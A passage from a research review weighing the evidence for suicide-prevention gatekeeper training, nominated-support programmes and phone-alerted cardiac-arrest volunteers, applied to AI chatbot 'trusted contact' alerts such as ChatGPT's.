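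Other school studies have conflicting results on behaviour. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022), a study of 12 German schools, found that trained staff had more conversations with students in need. But one American study in the review by Mo and colleagues found that counsellors and teachers who had taken QPR questioned and referred fewer students than untrained colleagues. That study had no measurements from before the course, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

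### Relatives and friends

Most of these trainees were professionals or school staff. A free online course from 113, the Dutch suicide prevention foundation, also attracted many people who were worried about someone in their own lives. It takes about an hour and follows the same three steps as QPR. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,182 people who took it, including 1,142 informal gatekeepers: 659 relatives and 288 friends of young people, and 195 others with a personal interest.

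| | Informal gatekeepers | Professionals and trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Number who started | 1,142 | 8,040 |
| Did not complete the questionnaire after the course | 40% | 15% |
| Self-rated knowledge, before and after (4 to 20) | 9.9 and 15.8 | 11.6 and 16.1 |
| Confidence, before and after (4 to 20) | 10.7 and 14.8 | 12.3 and 15.5 |

Informal gatekeepers started with less knowledge and confidence than the professionals and nearly caught up. Relatives scored lowest before the course, and their knowledge rose the most. But participants rated themselves, so the scores may partly reflect relief at receiving useful information.

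The dropout rate suggests that a company might struggle to get its users' contacts to finish training. 40% of these people didn't reach the final questionnaire, even though they had chosen to take a course about suicide, many of them because of a particular young person. A friend who has just accepted an invitation from ChatGPT, and has no reason to expect trouble soon, would probably be less patient. If the company made an hour's course compulsory, some friends would presumably decline the role.

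Only about one in seven informal gatekeepers answered the survey three months later. Among those who did, knowledge and confidence had slipped but were still well above their starting levels. Of everyone who answered, 40% had talked to a young person with suicidal thoughts since the course, and 27% had helped one find support. Informal gatekeepers had about 1.75 times the odds of having had such a conversation, which implies that roughly half of them did.

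That doesn't mean the course worked better for them. They were more likely to know a suicidal young person, and von Spreckelsen and colleagues put people who had met nobody at risk in the same group as those who had met someone and said nothing. The researchers also didn't ask about conversations before the course, so it's impossible to tell how many of the later ones would have happened without it.

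People who finished the course with more knowledge or confidence were no more likely to talk to a young person afterwards. Confidence also predicted behaviour poorly in Georgia. Confidence at the three-month survey was weakly related to having had a conversation, perhaps because having one makes people more confident. People who had taken further training were more likely to have talked to someone, but those already dealing with a crisis also have more reason to take a second course.

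Some participants, mostly professionals, described difficulties, often with young people who resisted help or didn't want their parents to know. Other participants had found a suitable service, but it had a long waiting list. If the alert goes to a parent, nobody has to decide whether to tell the parents, but the teenager may be just as angry that they were told.

In an Australian trial, Chakouch and colleagues randomly assigned 524 adults to the online version of QPR or to Recognise and Respond, a new course with Australian case studies and services. About 42% of participants had cared for someone who was suicidal or had attempted suicide. Both courses took 60 to 90 minutes. Both raised confidence by more than four points on a 24-point range, and the gain lasted three months, but QPR improved attitudes more than Recognise and Respond did.

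The researchers had decided in advance to call the new course as good as QPR if it was less than five points worse. That margin was generous. Neither course raised confidence by five points right after training, so a course that taught nothing would have come close to passing. The generous margin hardly matters, though, because the difference between the courses was small. A bigger limitation is that the trial had no untrained group and didn't measure helping behaviour.

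### Practice compared with reading and listening

Cross and colleagues tested whether practice helps. They gave 91 school staff and 56 parents the one-hour QPR course. About half, chosen at random beforehand, stayed another 25 minutes to watch a demonstration and practise in threes. Everyone then talked to an actor playing a distressed student, on video, and did so again three months later with a different actor. Raters who didn't know who had practised scored the conversations.

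This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it shows what people said. The maximum score was 15.

| | Course plus practice | Course only |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill score right after training | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Average skill score three months later | 11.0 | 10.5 |

After three months, the people who had practised scored about the same as those who hadn't had scored on the day of the course, so 25 minutes of practice roughly made up for three months of forgetting. Practice mostly improved listening and asking clarifying questions. Its effect on asking directly about suicide was smaller and could have been chance, but the trainers had already made the whole group say "are you thinking of killing yourself" aloud during the lecture, which takes a few seconds and may have given everyone some of the benefit of practice.

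Cross and colleagues also counted how many people did well enough on every suicide-specific step: asking directly, persuading the student to get help and making a usable referral. Right after training, 56% did, but three months later 41% did. Practice made no difference to these shares. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 10% met this standard before training and 54% afterwards, so even 41% is probably a large improvement on no training.

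Trainees' confidence, however, didn't fall. Only 67 people answered the questions about it, but the contrast suggests that trainees may not notice their skills fading. If a company asked its trusted contacts whether they still felt prepared, people who needed a refresher would probably say yes.

Parents did about as well as school staff overall but were worse at making a referral. The gap had widened three months later, when parents averaged 2.3 out of 3 on referral and staff 2.6. School staff can send a student to the school counsellor, whereas a parent has to know which service to call. An alert could help by giving one local number, though the system would need the family's approximate location.

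The test was easier than real life. Parents talked to an actor playing someone else's child, which is less frightening than talking to their own. The actor also agreed to go for help as soon as the adult suggested somewhere specific, while the Dutch participants had met young people who refused to go.

### Practising with simulated people

Actors are expensive, and Cross and colleagues had to train each of theirs for six hours. Computer simulations are cheaper. In *Virtual Role-play*, a study of a program called Kognito At-Risk, 33,703 American middle school teachers and other educators practised talking to simulated students in distress. Three months later, they felt better prepared, more confident and more likely to step in than before the course. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it probably overstates the benefit.

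A modern chatbot could go further by playing a specific kind of person and responding to whatever the trainee says. A father could practise with a simulated 15-year-old who shrugs, changes the subject and insists she was joking. The companies that send the alerts already have the technology to do this. They would need to make the simulated teenager realistically stubborn, because one who opened up too easily would teach parents to expect too much. Some parents would also find the exercise upsetting. Because of that risk, Cross and colleagues checked on every trainee after the first conversation with an actor.

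None of the trials described here used a chatbot as the practice partner. A useful trial would randomly assign parents either to practise with a chatbot or to read the same advice. A few months later, researchers would score how the parents respond to an actor playing someone at risk, rather than only asking how confident they feel.

### What a lesson lasting minutes could achieve

A lesson for alert recipients could be much shorter than QPR. It could leave out the statistics and warning signs, which mainly help people notice that someone is at risk, because the alert already serves that purpose. It would still need to cover how to ask about suicide, how to respond to a "yes", when not to leave the person alone, and whom to call. Someone could read that in about three minutes, though doing it would be much harder.

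Studies of hospital advice offer some support for teaching this little. At the Colorado hospital, the share of parents who locked up their medicines rose sharply after they received about five minutes of advice and a free box. Such short instructions probably help less with a conversation about suicide, which depends on how the other person reacts, than with locking a cabinet, a single task that needs nobody else's agreement.

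The best time for the lesson is also unclear. A contact who has just accepted the role may have time to practise but might not get an alert for a year, if ever. In the trials that Liu and colleagues pooled, the effect on knowledge after more than five months was about a third of its original size. Chen and colleagues recommend a refresher after six months for this reason. But the Georgia trial can't show whether its refreshers helped, because the researchers didn't assign them at random.

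People have no time to forget a lesson that comes with the alert, but a frightened father can't take in much, and he shouldn't spend 25 minutes on role-play while his daughter is alone upstairs. The alert could work like QPR's wallet card, with one question to ask and one number to call.

The two approaches would probably work best together, as in the programme that Burke's team is developing for parents who use MMGuardian. A contact could say the question aloud a few times when accepting the role, then see the same words at the top of any alert. They would then only have to recognise the question, which is easier than remembering it. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving volunteers the short lesson and, six months later, sending them a simulated alert just before they meet an actor. Only half the alerts would include the question.

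## Whether trained or nominated helpers improve outcomes for people at risk

A father can feel well prepared after a suicide prevention course and still not help his daughter. Few studies have followed people at risk closely enough to check the worked example's assumption that a recipient's action helps 60% of the time. This is partly because suicide attempts are uncommon and deaths are rare, so a study may need thousands of participants, or many years, to detect a difference.

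### Mental Health First Aid

More than six million people have taken Mental Health First Aid, a course that began in Australia in 2000. It is longer and broader than QPR. A systematic review titled *Mental Health First Aid* reports that the standard version takes 12 hours in Australia and 8 in the United States. Trainees learn about several mental illnesses and the crises that go with them. They also learn a sequence of steps, from approaching the person and dealing with any crisis to encouraging professional help.

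*Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health*, a 2023 Cochrane review, found 21 randomised trials with 22,604 participants. Only three, with 3,939 participants, could help answer its main question of whether people in communities that received the training had better mental health six to twelve months later than people in communities that did not. The pooled odds ratio was 0.88, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% interval ran from 0.61 to 1.28, so the result is compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and some harm.

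Cochrane judged all of these results at high risk of bias and rated the evidence as very uncertain. No trial measured whether people used mental health services more over that period, and the reviewers found no published data on harms.

Some commentators took the review to mean that the training doesn't work. In *Mental health first aid training works*, Morgan, Reavley and Ross (2023), from the University of Melbourne, objected that a lack of good evidence doesn't show that the training has no effect. They also pointed out that several of the trials measured everyone's mental health, whether or not they had received first aid.

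The second point matters a lot because training can greatly help the few people it reaches while barely changing the rate of poor mental health across a town. Suppose 20% of people in a town have poor mental health in a given year, trained residents reach a tenth of them, and the help works for a third of those they reach. The share with poor mental health falls only from 20% to about 19.3%, an odds ratio of roughly 0.96. A trial with 3,939 participants would almost certainly miss a difference that small.

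Their other arguments are weaker. They compare the course with physical first aid, which nobody wants to abandon even though they found no good trial showing that general first aid training improves patients' health. But a helper can usually see whether bleeding has stopped, so experts on physical first aid have had much clearer feedback about which techniques work. They also say that researchers usually study harms in evaluations that Cochrane's rules exclude. Without an untrained group, though, such evaluations can't easily show whether the help caused a bad outcome. And they accept that nobody has yet shown that the training improves the mental health of the people who receive help, so their title overstates their case.

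The other review, *Mental Health First Aid*, covered both what trainees did and how recipients fared. Nine of its 31 studies were rigorous enough to judge the course. Three of those found that trainees used the skills more often afterwards, and six found no change, although four of the six had lost too many participants to detect a change. Only one of the rigorous studies asked recipients what help they got. In that study, students whose teachers had taken the course said the teachers gave them more information about mental health but no more help, and the students' mental health did not improve.

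Morgan, Fischer and colleagues (2019) ran the trial closest to the situation of a parent who gets an alert. They compared parents who took a Mental Health First Aid course with parents who took a different course, and asked their teenage children how well their parents supported them when they were struggling. The two groups' answers did not differ after one, two or three years, and neither did the teenagers' mental health. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and most of the teenagers were presumably never in a crisis that called for first aid. Some of the researchers worked for Mental Health First Aid Australia, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against the course.

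### QPR in European schools

The Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE) trial tested whether training school staff prevents suicide attempts. From late 2009, Danuta Wasserman and colleagues randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries to one of four programmes. The 11,110 pupils were mostly about 15 years old. In schools assigned to QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), the staff training programme, staff got a two-hour lecture and an hour of role-play, according to *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing*, a review of school programmes.

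| Programme | Pupils | Odds ratio for a new suicide attempt after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| QPR for teachers and other staff | 2,692 | 0.70 (not statistically significant) |
| Lessons and role-play for pupils | 2,721 | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| Screening by health professionals | 2,764 | 0.65 (not statistically significant) |
| Posters only | 2,933 | Comparison group |

The trial recorded too few suicide attempts to conclude that teaching pupils works and training their teachers doesn't. Fourteen pupils who had the lessons reported a new attempt, compared with 34 in the schools that only had posters. In a commentary for the National Elf Service, a website that appraises mental health research, Stephen Wood noted that the trial could reliably detect only a halving of attempts. A rough calculation from the number of attempts suggests that the QPR result is consistent with anything from more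 than halving the odds of an attempt to raising them by about a fifth.

Wood also criticised the researchers for making several comparisons without correcting for the number. Three programmes and two follow-ups gave six chances to find an effect, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and the lessons' p-value was 0.014. Wasserman and her colleague Vladimir Carli replied that they had analysed all four groups together in one model and had avoided comparing the programmes with each other to limit this problem. They also argued that researchers should measure what adolescents do, rather than only their knowledge and attitudes, even though that takes very large samples. The Georgia trial of QPR, in which confidence rose far more than helping did, supports this argument.

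SEYLE's great strength is that it assigned schools at random, so its four groups of schools should have been similar at the start. But only 41% of eligible pupils took part. The analysis also left out anyone who had ever attempted suicide or recently had serious suicidal thoughts, including the 516 pupils whose families the researchers phoned. An AI alert is usually about someone like them. SEYLE tested whether trained staff can prevent a first attempt among pupils who seemed safe, which is a different and probably harder task than helping one pupil already known to be in danger.

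### Suicide rates in American counties

Evaluations of the Garrett Lee Smith programme measure deaths across more people than a trial could. The programme gives US federal money to states and tribal communities for youth suicide prevention, and they have spent it most often on gatekeeper training. In *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*, Walrath and Garraza compared counties where the programme paid for training with counties where it didn't, matching them on many characteristics, including earlier death rates. A year after the training, the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 was significantly lower in the counties that had it.

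*Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 2015. After one year, the trained counties had 0.9 fewer suicides per 100,000 young people, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*. The rate was still lower after two years.

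*Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* (2015) compared 466 counties in the programme with 1,161 others and found a shorter-lived benefit, this time for non-fatal attempts. According to The Athena Forum's summary, the researchers estimated that the programme may have prevented more than 79,000 attempts between 2008 and 2011. The effect did not last beyond a year, and they suspected that local efforts had lost momentum.

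ACAMH's *Long-term youth suicide prevention programs can have sustained effects* estimates 3.32 fewer deaths per 100,000 young people over four years after a single year of activity, and 13.3 fewer over seven years after four consecutive years. The larger estimate is almost exactly four times the smaller one, and so are both ends of its interval. This suggests the statistical model added up the same yearly effect four times. If so, the two figures don't provide separate evidence that longer programmes work better, though supporters of the programme often stress that counties with more years of funding had better results.

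A bigger problem is that the counties were not randomly assigned. A county that wins a grant and organises training may also have more committed officials, better clinics or a school district that was already worried about suicide. The researchers checked for this by looking at people over 23, whom the programme did not target, and found no similar fall in attempts. That makes a general improvement in local health care a less likely explanation, but something else that helped only young people could still explain the result.

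The researchers also used gatekeeper training as a marker that the whole programme was active in a county, so other prevention work may account for some of the benefit. Nobody can tell from a county's suicide rate whether anyone who took the training spoke to a person at risk. Still, SEYLE's estimate for QPR also pointed towards a benefit. Together, the county findings and SEYLE make it more likely than not that training many adults prevents some suicidal behaviour, though they provide little evidence about what one prepared parent can achieve.

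### Adults whom suicidal teenagers chose

Cheryl King, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has led the research that most resembles a trusted contact feature. In her Youth-Nominated Support Team, teenagers hospitalized for suicide risk named people to support them after they went home, and professionals taught those people how to help.

King and colleagues tested an early version on 289 adolescents, who could also nominate a friend of their own age. *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* reports no overall effect on suicidal thoughts, attempts or daily functioning after six months. Girls in the programme improved more than other girls on some measures, but one gain appeared only when the researchers counted only girls who had received the programme. That gain may partly reflect differences between families who followed through and those who didn't.

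The second version allowed only adults and lasted three months. The trial included 448 patients aged 13 to 17 at two hospitals, all of whom had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. King's team randomly assigned 223 to the programme on top of their usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates social programmes, describes what the programme involved:

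1. Each teenager nominated caring adults from family, school or elsewhere, with help from a specialist. The average was 3.4, and three quarters of the teenagers included a parent.
2. The specialist contacted the adults and invited them to take part.
3. The adults had a session of about an hour on the teenager's condition, the treatment plan and the reasons for it, warning signs, emergency services, and how to talk with adolescents.
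4. The adults aimed to see or speak to the teenager every week. They talked about recent activities, listened to worries, helped solve problems and encouraged the teenager to stay in treatment.
5. The specialist phoned each adult weekly to answer questions and discuss concerns.

The specialists were psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses with at least three years' experience. They had 12 hours of training in the programme and had to pass an exam. The team recorded their sessions to check that they followed the manual.

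Even with this support, some of the adults did not stay involved. The teenagers nominated about 765 adults, but only 656 received the weekly calls, according to the University of Michigan Depression Center's *New study suggests long-term impacts of Youth-Nominated Support Team approach*. About one in seven apparently never took part. The National Mentoring Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*, a commentary for people who run mentoring schemes, adds that the adults made an average of 9.5 contacts each over the 12 weeks. Almost a third of the teenagers had fewer than two adults who kept in touch throughout.

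The early results were modest. Among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once, suicidal thoughts fell faster in the programme group than in the comparison group during the first six weeks, but the difference then disappeared. Among those without multiple attempts, the programme group functioned slightly better in daily life at three and twelve months. The programme had no effect on suicide attempts, and after a year the two groups were about equally depressed and hopeless. By then, about a fifth of each group had dropped out of the assessments.

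A 2019 emergency department trial by Wharff and colleagues produced a similar pattern. Families functioned better at the last follow-up (effect size 0.53), but the young people's suicidal thoughts were no different (−0.01), according to *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions*. Relationships may be easier to improve than suicidal thinking, at least within a year.

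### The deaths that came later

CrimeSolutions originally rated the support team programme as having no effects. It changed the rating to "Promising" after King, Arango and colleagues (2019) searched national death records for all 448 participants, 11 to 14 years after they joined the trial (*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*).

| | Support team | Usual treatment only |
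|---|---|---|
| Therapy sessions in the first year (average) | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Medication appointments in the first year (average) | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Had outpatient drug or alcohol treatment in the first year | 12.1% | 6.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 2 of 223 | 13 of 225 |
| Deaths by suicide | 1 | 3 |
| Deaths by drug overdose | 0 | 8 |

The death rate was 6.6 times as high in the group without a support team, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 29, so the true benefit could be very large or fairly small. With three more deaths in the support team group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The difference in suicides alone could easily be due to chance.

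Three features of the trial make the result more credible. The researchers counted everyone they had randomly assigned, whether or not their adults kept in touch, and the staff who matched the death records didn't know which group each person had been in. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) also notes that the support team group had used somewhat more alcohol and drugs before the trial, which should have made the programme's results look worse.

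But King's team had not planned to treat deaths as a main outcome, and a study that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a striking difference by chance. For this reason, Arnold Ventures warns that the result may be a false positive and wants another trial.

The proposed explanation is also somewhat weak. King suggests that small benefits built on each other over the years. Most of the difference in deaths came from overdoses, but the extra drug and alcohol treatment would have had to be remarkably effective to account for eight fewer overdose deaths, because only about 14 more teenagers received it (12.1% compared with 6.0%). Perhaps the teenagers learned to accept help from adults and kept doing so, but no one measured that.

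Other trials give little reason to expect such a large effect. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* pooled 24 trials of therapy with 3,470 adolescents who had harmed themselves. There were 6 deaths among those offered the therapy and 15 in the comparison groups, but the difference was not significant in the pooled analysis.

Researchers are now adapting King's programme for new groups. A Columbia University pilot of a version for young people on probation is recruiting 40 participants, and a University of California, Irvine study of a version for people at high risk of psychosis has enrolled 70 people. Another pilot combines therapy with a computer-assisted version for 15 Black adolescents. These studies can show whether people like the programme and stick with it, but they are far too small to test whether it saves lives. A trial able to detect even a halving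 of the death rate would need about 1,500 adolescents and more than a decade.

### How much less a trusted contact gets

King's trials and OpenAI's Trusted Contact both start with a nomination but otherwise have little in common, so the trials' encouraging results may not apply to Trusted Contact.

| Step | Youth-Nominated Support Team | ChatGPT Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Several adults, chosen with a specialist and approved by the parents | One adult, chosen by the user alone |
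| Learning the role | About an hour with a professional, tailored to this teenager | An invitation that explains the role |
| Before a crisis | Contact about once a week | Whatever contact the two already have |
| When risk appears | The adult already knows the warning signs and the treatment plan | An alert with a link to general guidance |
| Support for the helper | A call from a professional every week for three months | None that OpenAI describes |
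| Care for the person at risk | Already in treatment | Possibly none |

The last row may matter most. The adults in King's study mainly encouraged teenagers to keep appointments that a hospital had already arranged. A friend who gets an alert from ChatGPT may have to persuade someone to look for a therapist, and in the European school study, few families managed this even after a professional had phoned them.

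Even with all its preparation, the programme had at best weak effects on suicidal thoughts, so an invitation and a link would probably not do better over the same period. However, the adults in King's trials made contact every week, whether or not anything was wrong, while an alert reaches the friend when danger seems highest. Help at that moment might achieve more than a routine visit, but King's trials didn't test this.

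A company could give helpers a professional to talk to, as the programme did, since this is what the alert most obviously lacks. In the worked example, a million linked users generated about 1,579 alerts a week. A half-hour call to each recipient would take about 790 hours a week, or the work of roughly 20 full-time counsellors. This would be expensive for a billion users, but far fewer than that have a linked contact, and the company could begin with recipients who ask for a call.

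Parents had the final say over the support team, and the National Mentoring Resource Center suggests that some may have steered it towards people their child found less helpful. It also reports that the researchers suspected weekly check-ins from a team of adults made some teenagers feel like more of a burden, though they had no data on this. Parents have no veto over an adult ChatGPT user's choice of contact, but the user may still feel like a burden when a company's alert prompts a friend to call.

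### Asking about suicide

In a randomised trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested the common fear that asking about suicide plants the idea. They gave a questionnaire to 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State, and half of the students got questions about suicide in theirs. Two days later, everyone answered the suicide questions. The students who had already seen them were no more distressed after the first questionnaire than the others, and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts in the second. The same was true of students at higher risk, such as those with symptoms of depression or a previous suicide attempt.

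This is strong evidence against the idea that the question itself is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about parents who ask in person, because a frightened parent's tone could upset a child in ways that a printed form can't. Two days is also a short time. The researchers tested only whether asking does harm, not whether it makes a child safer, which depends on what the parent does if the child says yes.

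Recipients still have good practical reasons to ask, because asking probably does little harm and the answer helps them judge how urgent the danger is. An alert could include one sentence to reassure those who hesitate to ask.

### Locking up medicines and guns

The hospital studies of advice to parents measured how families stored medicines and guns, but did not establish whether fewer young people later harmed themselves.

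In another 2005 study, on gun storage, David Grossman and colleagues compared 106 guns that young people had used in suicide attempts or accidental shootings with 480 guns from other homes with children. The odds that a gun had been involved in an incident were about 73% lower if its owner kept it locked. The odds were also much lower if the owner stored the gun unloaded or kept the ammunition locked.

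Families who lock up their guns may be more careful in other ways, so locks probably don't account for all of the benefit. A comparison of guns also can't show how many young people turned to another method. Even so, attempts with a gun are so often fatal that a delay, or a switch to almost any other method, would save some lives.

The two sets of findings don't fully match, because brief advice has its clearest effect on how parents store medicines, whereas Grossman's results concern guns. To find out whether advice in an alert protects anyone, researchers would need to randomly vary whether the alert includes it, ask parents what they locked up, and follow the young people's hospital records for at least a year.

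## Volunteers sent by phone alert to cardiac arrests and overdoses

When emergency services alert volunteers by phone to a stranger's cardiac arrest, the app logs the volunteers' responses, and ambulance crews record what happened before the ambulance arrived. In most trials, these alerts got more patients treated sooner, but no trial has shown that the alerts increased survival.

### From the emergency call to the patient

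In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The patient usually dies within minutes unless someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly by pressing hard and fast on the chest. A defibrillator, a portable device that gives an electric shock, can restore a normal heart rhythm in some patients.

*Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests* (Delardes, Gregers and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Australian state of Victoria sends volunteers. When the call-taker judges that a patient's heart has stopped, the ambulance service sends paramedics, guides the caller through CPR and alerts volunteers through an app called GoodSAM. The app alerts the three nearest volunteers within 500 metres in cities, or 5 kilometres in rural areas, and keeps alerting others until three have accepted. A map shows them public defibrillators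 they can collect on the way. Dispatchers can cancel the alert, and volunteers have no legal duty to accept it.

The scheme first accepted only health professionals and emergency workers. It is now open to any adult with a smartphone who is willing and able to do hands-only CPR, according to Ambulance Victoria's *Call, Push, Shock allows Karl to keep running*.

The service does not alert volunteers if the call-taker knows that the arrest followed a hanging, an overdose or an assault, presumably to protect the volunteers. The main Swedish trial also excluded suicides and poisonings, according to a copy of its registration on Syfrah. So the cardiac studies provide almost no evidence about sending volunteers to people who have tried to kill themselves.

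Whether volunteers are alerted depends heavily on the dispatcher's judgement. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in the Copenhagen region alerted volunteers in only 57% of 4,320 cardiac arrests that met the criteria. Some of these omissions were sensible, for example when an ambulance was already close. But among patients over 80, dispatchers alerted volunteers for 59% of the men and 46% of the women, a gap that surprised the dispatchers themselves. One possible reason is that cardiac arrest is harder to recognise in women over the phone.

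Company staff who review flagged conversations make a similar judgement and could have similar blind spots. OpenAI or Meta could check by comparing how often reviewers send alerts about boys and girls who wrote similar things. Dispatchers in Copenhagen began alerting volunteers more often after their service discussed the findings with them and made the alert button easier to reach.

### More resuscitation, but no clear gain in survival

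Mattias Ringh and colleagues published the first large randomised trial of these alerts in 2015. According to Healio (2015), a medical news site, 9,828 people trained in CPR signed up in Stockholm. When a cardiac arrest occurred, the system looked for volunteers within 500 metres and randomly either alerted them or did not.

| Trial | Comparison | Bystander CPR | Bystander use of a defibrillator | Alive after 30 days |
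|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 667 arrests | Volunteers alerted or not | 62% and 48% | | 11.2% and 8.6% (not significant) |
| Two Swedish regions, 947 arrests | Volunteers told to fetch a defibrillator or to go straight to the patient | | Attached: 13.2% and 9.5% (not significant) | |
| Copenhagen region, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away | Volunteers alerted or not | 86% and 75% | Shock given: 14% and 6% | 13% and 14% (not significant) |
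| Copenhagen region, volunteers under 3 minutes away | Volunteers alerted or not | | | 15% and 17% (not significant) |

The Stockholm CPR figures come from *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of ways to reduce delays. The trial was too small to show whether the difference in survival was real.

*Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators* (Berglund, Hollenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the second trial, in which both groups of volunteers got an alert, with different instructions. Only 31% of the volunteers who used the app followed their instructions. Karolinska Institutet (2022), the medical university in Stockholm, said the researchers think many volunteers had a defibrillator nearby and decided for themselves what would work best.

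That may have been good for the patients, but it made the two groups too similar for a fair test. Most of these volunteers improvised even though they had signed up for a simple physical task, so a company can't assume that parents will follow the advice in its alerts on what to say to their child.

The Copenhagen trial is the most informative on survival. It covered 2,060 suspected arrests, according to the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026). Alerting volunteers more than doubled the share of patients who got a shock from a bystander, at least where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, but the trial found no difference in survival. The researchers had no safety concerns. A rough calculation combining the two distance groups suggests that the alerts are unlikely to have raised survival by more than two or three percentage points, though a smaller gain would still be worth having.

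Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, attributes the result to fast ambulances. They arrived in about seven minutes, which left volunteers little time to do anything the crew wouldn't have done soon afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a similar trial somewhere with slower ambulances.

ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (November 2026) describes a more discouraging result. An app that summoned nearby volunteers did not significantly increase bystander CPR or defibrillator use. Alerts therefore don't always produce more help, even when the emergency is physical and the task is clear.

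### Why earlier studies looked better

Before these results, most evidence came from comparing patients whom volunteers reached with patients they did not. Healio (2023) reported one such study, in which alerts were associated with more CPR, more defibrillator use and better survival.

Delardes and colleagues analysed 9,196 cardiac arrests in Victoria, Australia, between 2018 and 2023. After they adjusted for age, location, ambulance delay and other factors, the odds of leaving hospital alive were 37% higher if a volunteer arrived before the ambulance than if no volunteer came. If 11% of patients survive without a volunteer, about 14.5% would survive when one arrives before the ambulance. Volunteers who arrived after the ambulance made no difference to survival.

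The raw survival rates were much closer, at 12.6% and 11.0%. The groups also differed in ways that are hard to adjust for. When a volunteer arrived first, more patients had a heart rhythm that a shock could correct (35% compared with 26%). Delardes and colleagues suggest that good early CPR may have preserved that rhythm. But these patients may also have collapsed more recently, and so had better chances before any volunteer reached them. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the Copenhagen trial deserves more weight.

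A Danish observational study of 21,413 cardiac arrests had a less favourable result. *Rapid action by bystanders plays a crucial role in cardiac arrest* (Hansen, 2026) reports that survival was about 2.5 times as high when someone already present began CPR as when treatment had to wait for a volunteer or an ambulance. Patients first treated by volunteers or other responders sent to the scene did no better than those first treated by ambulance crews. Søren Mikkelsen, who led the study, stressed that failing to find a benefit doesn't prove there is none. The 2.5-fold difference probably overstates the benefit of immediate CPR, because people who collapse in front of others differ from those who collapse alone.

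Mikkelsen would rather spend money on teaching the public and improving telephone guidance. However, Pkhakadze (2026), in *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*, reports that survival did not rise under a North Carolina programme that combined community education with changes to ambulance care.

### How many volunteers accept, and how many get there first

Few studies report whether volunteers saw an alert, so it is usually unclear whether a volunteer ignored an alert or missed it. Ambulance Victoria describes a volunteer who happened to be at the scene throughout but found several GoodSAM alerts only after paramedics had taken the patient away.

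The figures that do exist use different denominators. Some count alerts, and others count emergencies.

| System | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PulsePoint, a North American CPR app | Alerts accepted | 23% |
| UnityPhilly, an overdose app | Alerts accepted | 17% (221 of 1,303) |
| UnityPhilly | Accepted alerts after which the volunteer arrived | 70% (155 of 221) |
| GoodSAM in Victoria | Arrests that a volunteer reached at all | 13% (1,158 of 9,196) |
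| GoodSAM in Victoria | Arrests that a volunteer reached before the ambulance | 6% (564 of 9,196) |
| An earlier Swedish app study | Arrests that a volunteer reached before the ambulance | 26% |
| Stockholm and Copenhagen | Arrests that a volunteer reached first | 37% (465 of 1,271) |

The earlier Swedish figure comes from the review *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Defibrillator Use in Sports*, which also reports that volunteers attached a defibrillator in only 9% of cases. The last row comes from *Smartphone Activated Volunteer Responders and Bystander Defibrillation for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Andelius, Hansen and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 81% of the arrests happened in private homes, where there are few passers-by to help.

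The Victorian figure is low partly because the scheme was new. Volunteers arrived first at 0.8% of eligible arrests in 2018. By 2023, the service had opened registration to the public and widened the search area in the city, and volunteers arrived first at 12.8%.

Services can tolerate low acceptance because they alert several people. In Philadelphia, 12% of alerts brought a volunteer to the scene. If five people each had a 12% chance of coming and decided independently, at least one would come 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). A trusted contact has no such backup, so if contacts turned up after only 12% of the true alerts that reviewers sent, the number of people helped in the worked example would fall from 327 to about 77.

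That is almost certainly too pessimistic for families. A parent may be in the next room, when a volunteer might be 15 minutes away, and has far more reason to go than a stranger does.

### Coaching someone who has no training

Emergency dispatchers talk callers through CPR rather than relying on what they remember from a course. Dispatchers in King County, Washington, began doing this by phone in 1983, and bystander CPR rose by half, according to *Time delays and capability of elderly to activate speaker function*. About 70% of cardiac arrests happen at home, and in 90% of cases the patient and the bystander know each other, according to the same paper. The typical rescuer is therefore a frightened relative, often alone, much like the recipient of an AI alert.

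A speakerphone lets the dispatcher count aloud and correct mistakes while the rescuer presses on the chest. With an old landline, the rescuer had to put the phone down to do this, then pick it up for the next instruction. *Real-Time Smartphone Guidance Improves Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Performance* (Vallianatou, Kapadohos and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with 204 adults in Greece in which live guidance from an app improved the CPR of both trained and untrained people.

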